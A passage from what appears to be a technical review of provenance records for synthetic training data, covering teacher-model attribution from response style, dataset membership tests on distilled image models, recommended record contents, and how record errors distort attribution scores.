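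The result is also weak evidence about the value of knowing the true source, because the same model wrote every passage. The source-based rule used only a classifier's uncertainty about a model absent from its training data. Goodfire's work on OLMo 2 is better evidence that a recorded generator can be useful, because removing the output of four generating models sharply reduced harmful responses. Records of source text can help too. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave judge models the exact source passage for each generated example, and the stronger judges became better at catching examples that misrepresented the passage.

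### Identifying a student's teacher

An outsider may have access only to the finished student model, not its training data. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) posed the problem of identifying a student's teacher from a list of candidate models. Comparing the wording of the student's answers with that of the candidates' answers was not enough, but grammatical patterns were a fairly strong clue.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, developed this into a method that uses nothing but the models' answers. They put the same prompts to the student and every candidate, replace each word with its part of speech, and count sequences of three to five. Llama 3.3, for example, likes numbered step headings, while Qwen-3 keeps writing "let me". Let $\delta_i(S,T)$ be the distance between student $S$'s answer to prompt $i$ and the usual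 patterns of candidate $T$. With $N$ prompts, the candidate's score is

$$Z(S,T)=\frac{1}{\sigma(T)}\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)\bigr]$$

Here $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance of the other candidates from $T$ on that prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the spread of those distances. Subtracting the average keeps a candidate from scoring low just because its style is ordinary and therefore close to that of the other candidates. The candidate with the lowest score is the most likely teacher.

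The researchers tested this method on twelve public models whose ancestors had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. Most had since gone through reinforcement learning or similar training with no new answers from DeepSeek-R1. The method identified DeepSeek-R1 from ten candidates for all twelve models, on each of four sets of prompts. In a separate test on small student models, it identified the right teacher for 18 of 19 students in mathematics and 15 of 19 in conversation. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the candidates, the method correctly identified none of the others as the teacher.

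However, fine-tuning a student on another model's answers erases the trace of its original teacher. Jang and colleagues gave 36 students a second round of 800 answers from a different teacher. A quarter of the way through, the method identified the new teacher in every case. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students and 1,000 answers, but excluded the new teacher from the candidates to see whether the original would rank first. It did for all 18 students after 2% of the second round (about 20 answers), for 15 after 5%, and for only 6 by the end, the number expected from guessing among three candidates.

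There is also a limit on what any such method can achieve. Suppose two training histories are equally likely beforehand, and let $\mathrm{TV}$ measure how much the resulting models' answers differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Nobody who sees only the answers can tell the histories apart more often than

$$\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2}$$

of the time. If $\mathrm{TV}$ is 0.1, the best possible accuracy is 55%. Failing to find a teacher's trace is therefore not evidence that the developer never used that teacher.

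*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) points out that models have learned from each other so much that their true teachers are often ambiguous. Jang and colleagues found that identifying the exact teacher became much less reliable when the list of candidates included its close relatives. The trace is also stylistic, so it may show that a student learned from DeepSeek-R1 but not whether its refusals came from there.

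### Traces of a whole collection

Distillation also hides the data that the teacher learned from. Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models*, trained teacher image generators on half of each of three image collections and kept the other half for comparison. Each teacher then produced 100,000 images, and the students trained only on those.

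Existing tests for whether a model was trained on a particular image check for signs of memorisation, such as unusually accurate reconstruction. These tests worked on the teacher models but did little better than chance on the student models, which were not trained on the original images.

A test on whole collections still worked. The researchers compared the student's images with a disputed collection and with similar images that the teacher had certainly never seen. To measure the distance between two collections they used the maximum mean discrepancy,

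$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=s_{11}+s_{22}-2s_{12}$$

where $s_{11}$ is the average similarity between two random images from the first collection, $s_{22}$ is the average for two from the second, and $s_{12}$ is the average for one image from each. If the student's output is consistently closer to the disputed collection, the teacher probably trained on it.

The test's accuracy was close to 100% when the whole disputed collection had been in the teacher's training set, and about 92% when only 30% of it had. Accuracy fell to 83% with 600 disputed images. The test can't settle a dispute about a single image, and it needs a comparison set known not to have been in the teacher's training set, which is hard to find when developers don't disclose their training data.

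This somewhat supports crediting collections as single units when the finer records are lost. But the test detects only that a teacher used a collection. Measuring how much that collection changed the student still requires training runs or an influence estimate.

### What a sufficient record would hold

Developers can recover little about the ancestry of training data afterwards, so they need to record that ancestry while they make the data. *OriginBlame* (2026), a tool for tracing training examples to their sources, cannot add provenance to an existing dataset. It also records only the direct link from raw data to final output, which would skip every draft in between.

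Each part of the record makes a different calculation possible:

| What to keep | What it allows |
|---|---|
| an identifier for every source, draft and output, and links between them | ordering sources before descendants, or removing them together |
| the full prompt, including instructions removed before training | crediting a policy or instruction that the student never saw |
| the exact version of the model and code | running the generator again without a source |
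| the sampling settings and random seed | repeating a generation with the same random numbers |
| every filter's decision, with the rejected candidates | measuring what the filter added |
| the list of examples in each training run | knowing which coalition produced the model |

*NeMo Data Designer* (2026) describes synthetic data as "selected, not merely generated". Measuring the effect of that selection requires the rejected candidates, which are probably the data developers are most tempted to delete. In the earlier filter example, training on unfiltered answers added 30 refusals and training on filtered ones added 40. A developer who had deleted the rejected answers could not have measured the 30, and so could not have credited the filter with the other 10.

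Keeping a record of each example's ancestry is practical. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for making post-training data, adds an entry to an example's history at every step and never edits earlier entries. It saves each rejected example with the reason for rejection, and its developers treat any silent deletion as a bug. *Poplar* (2026) records the prompt, random seeds and filter history for each image in a generated set, and keeps a separate file on the rejects.

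The links also need to record the type of relation. Chang and Zhu recommend distinguishing "generated from" from relations such as "selected into" and "reviewed as". If a link records only that two examples are related, it doesn't show which one a source-first rule should count first.

Their audit of synthetic speech data shows that details of how the data was generated and checked tend to go missing. The later records were good enough to show that two training runs had used the same 182 examples and that the stored outputs matched the 39 test items exactly. The earlier records were much weaker. They listed the generating models under aliases that can point to different versions over time, omitted the speech model and code used to produce each clip, and gave no version number for one of the checking prompts. Nobody could therefore rerun exactly the same pipeline, with or without a given scenario.

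That is one small pipeline, but others have similar gaps. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial purchasing, lists the records that would connect its sample cases to the training data. For those cases, it has not established which source each output came from or which prompt templates were used at the time.

### What errors in the record do to the scores

The effect of a wrong link depends on the rule. In the invented mix, H alone gains 40 points, S alone 50 and both together 60. Suppose a model really did make S from H, but the record omits the link or has it backwards. H's score would be:

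| Rule | Correct record | Link missing | Link backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, rewrites stay without their source | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Source first | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Shapley, rewrites disappear with their source | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| H and S merged | 60 for the pair | 25 | 60 for the pair |

Symmetric scoring of existing files is unaffected, because it never uses the link.

A mistake about which set came first can make source-first scoring credit the wrong set with as much as the whole overlap, here 30 points. A developer who knows that the order is in doubt can report a range of scores.

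Rules that remove descendants along with their source are the most sensitive to errors in recorded ancestry. If the link between H and S were recorded backwards, the developer would discard H whenever S was missing, and H's score would fall from 50 to 5. An invented link distorts scores in a similar way. P and Q, the two refusals that people wrote independently, should get 22.5 each under symmetric scoring. If Q were wrongly recorded as a model's output made from P, P would get 42.5 and Q would get 2.5.

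Regeneration requires the prompt and the model as well as the link. If the original model is unavailable and a newer model writes better refusals unaided, gaining 40 points instead of 30, H's score drops from 35 to 30, which is a tolerable error. The developer can't do the calculation without the prompt and a comparable model.

Merging still works when a link between two texts points the wrong way, but it can go wrong when unrelated texts are merged or related ones are split. It is also the easiest of the three to apply without records, because similarity can show that two texts are related even when it can't show which came first. Heavy rewriting weakens that evidence too.

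Every rule, including the symmetric one, still depends on the list of files the model trained on. If that list is wrong, the scores apply to a model trained on different files.
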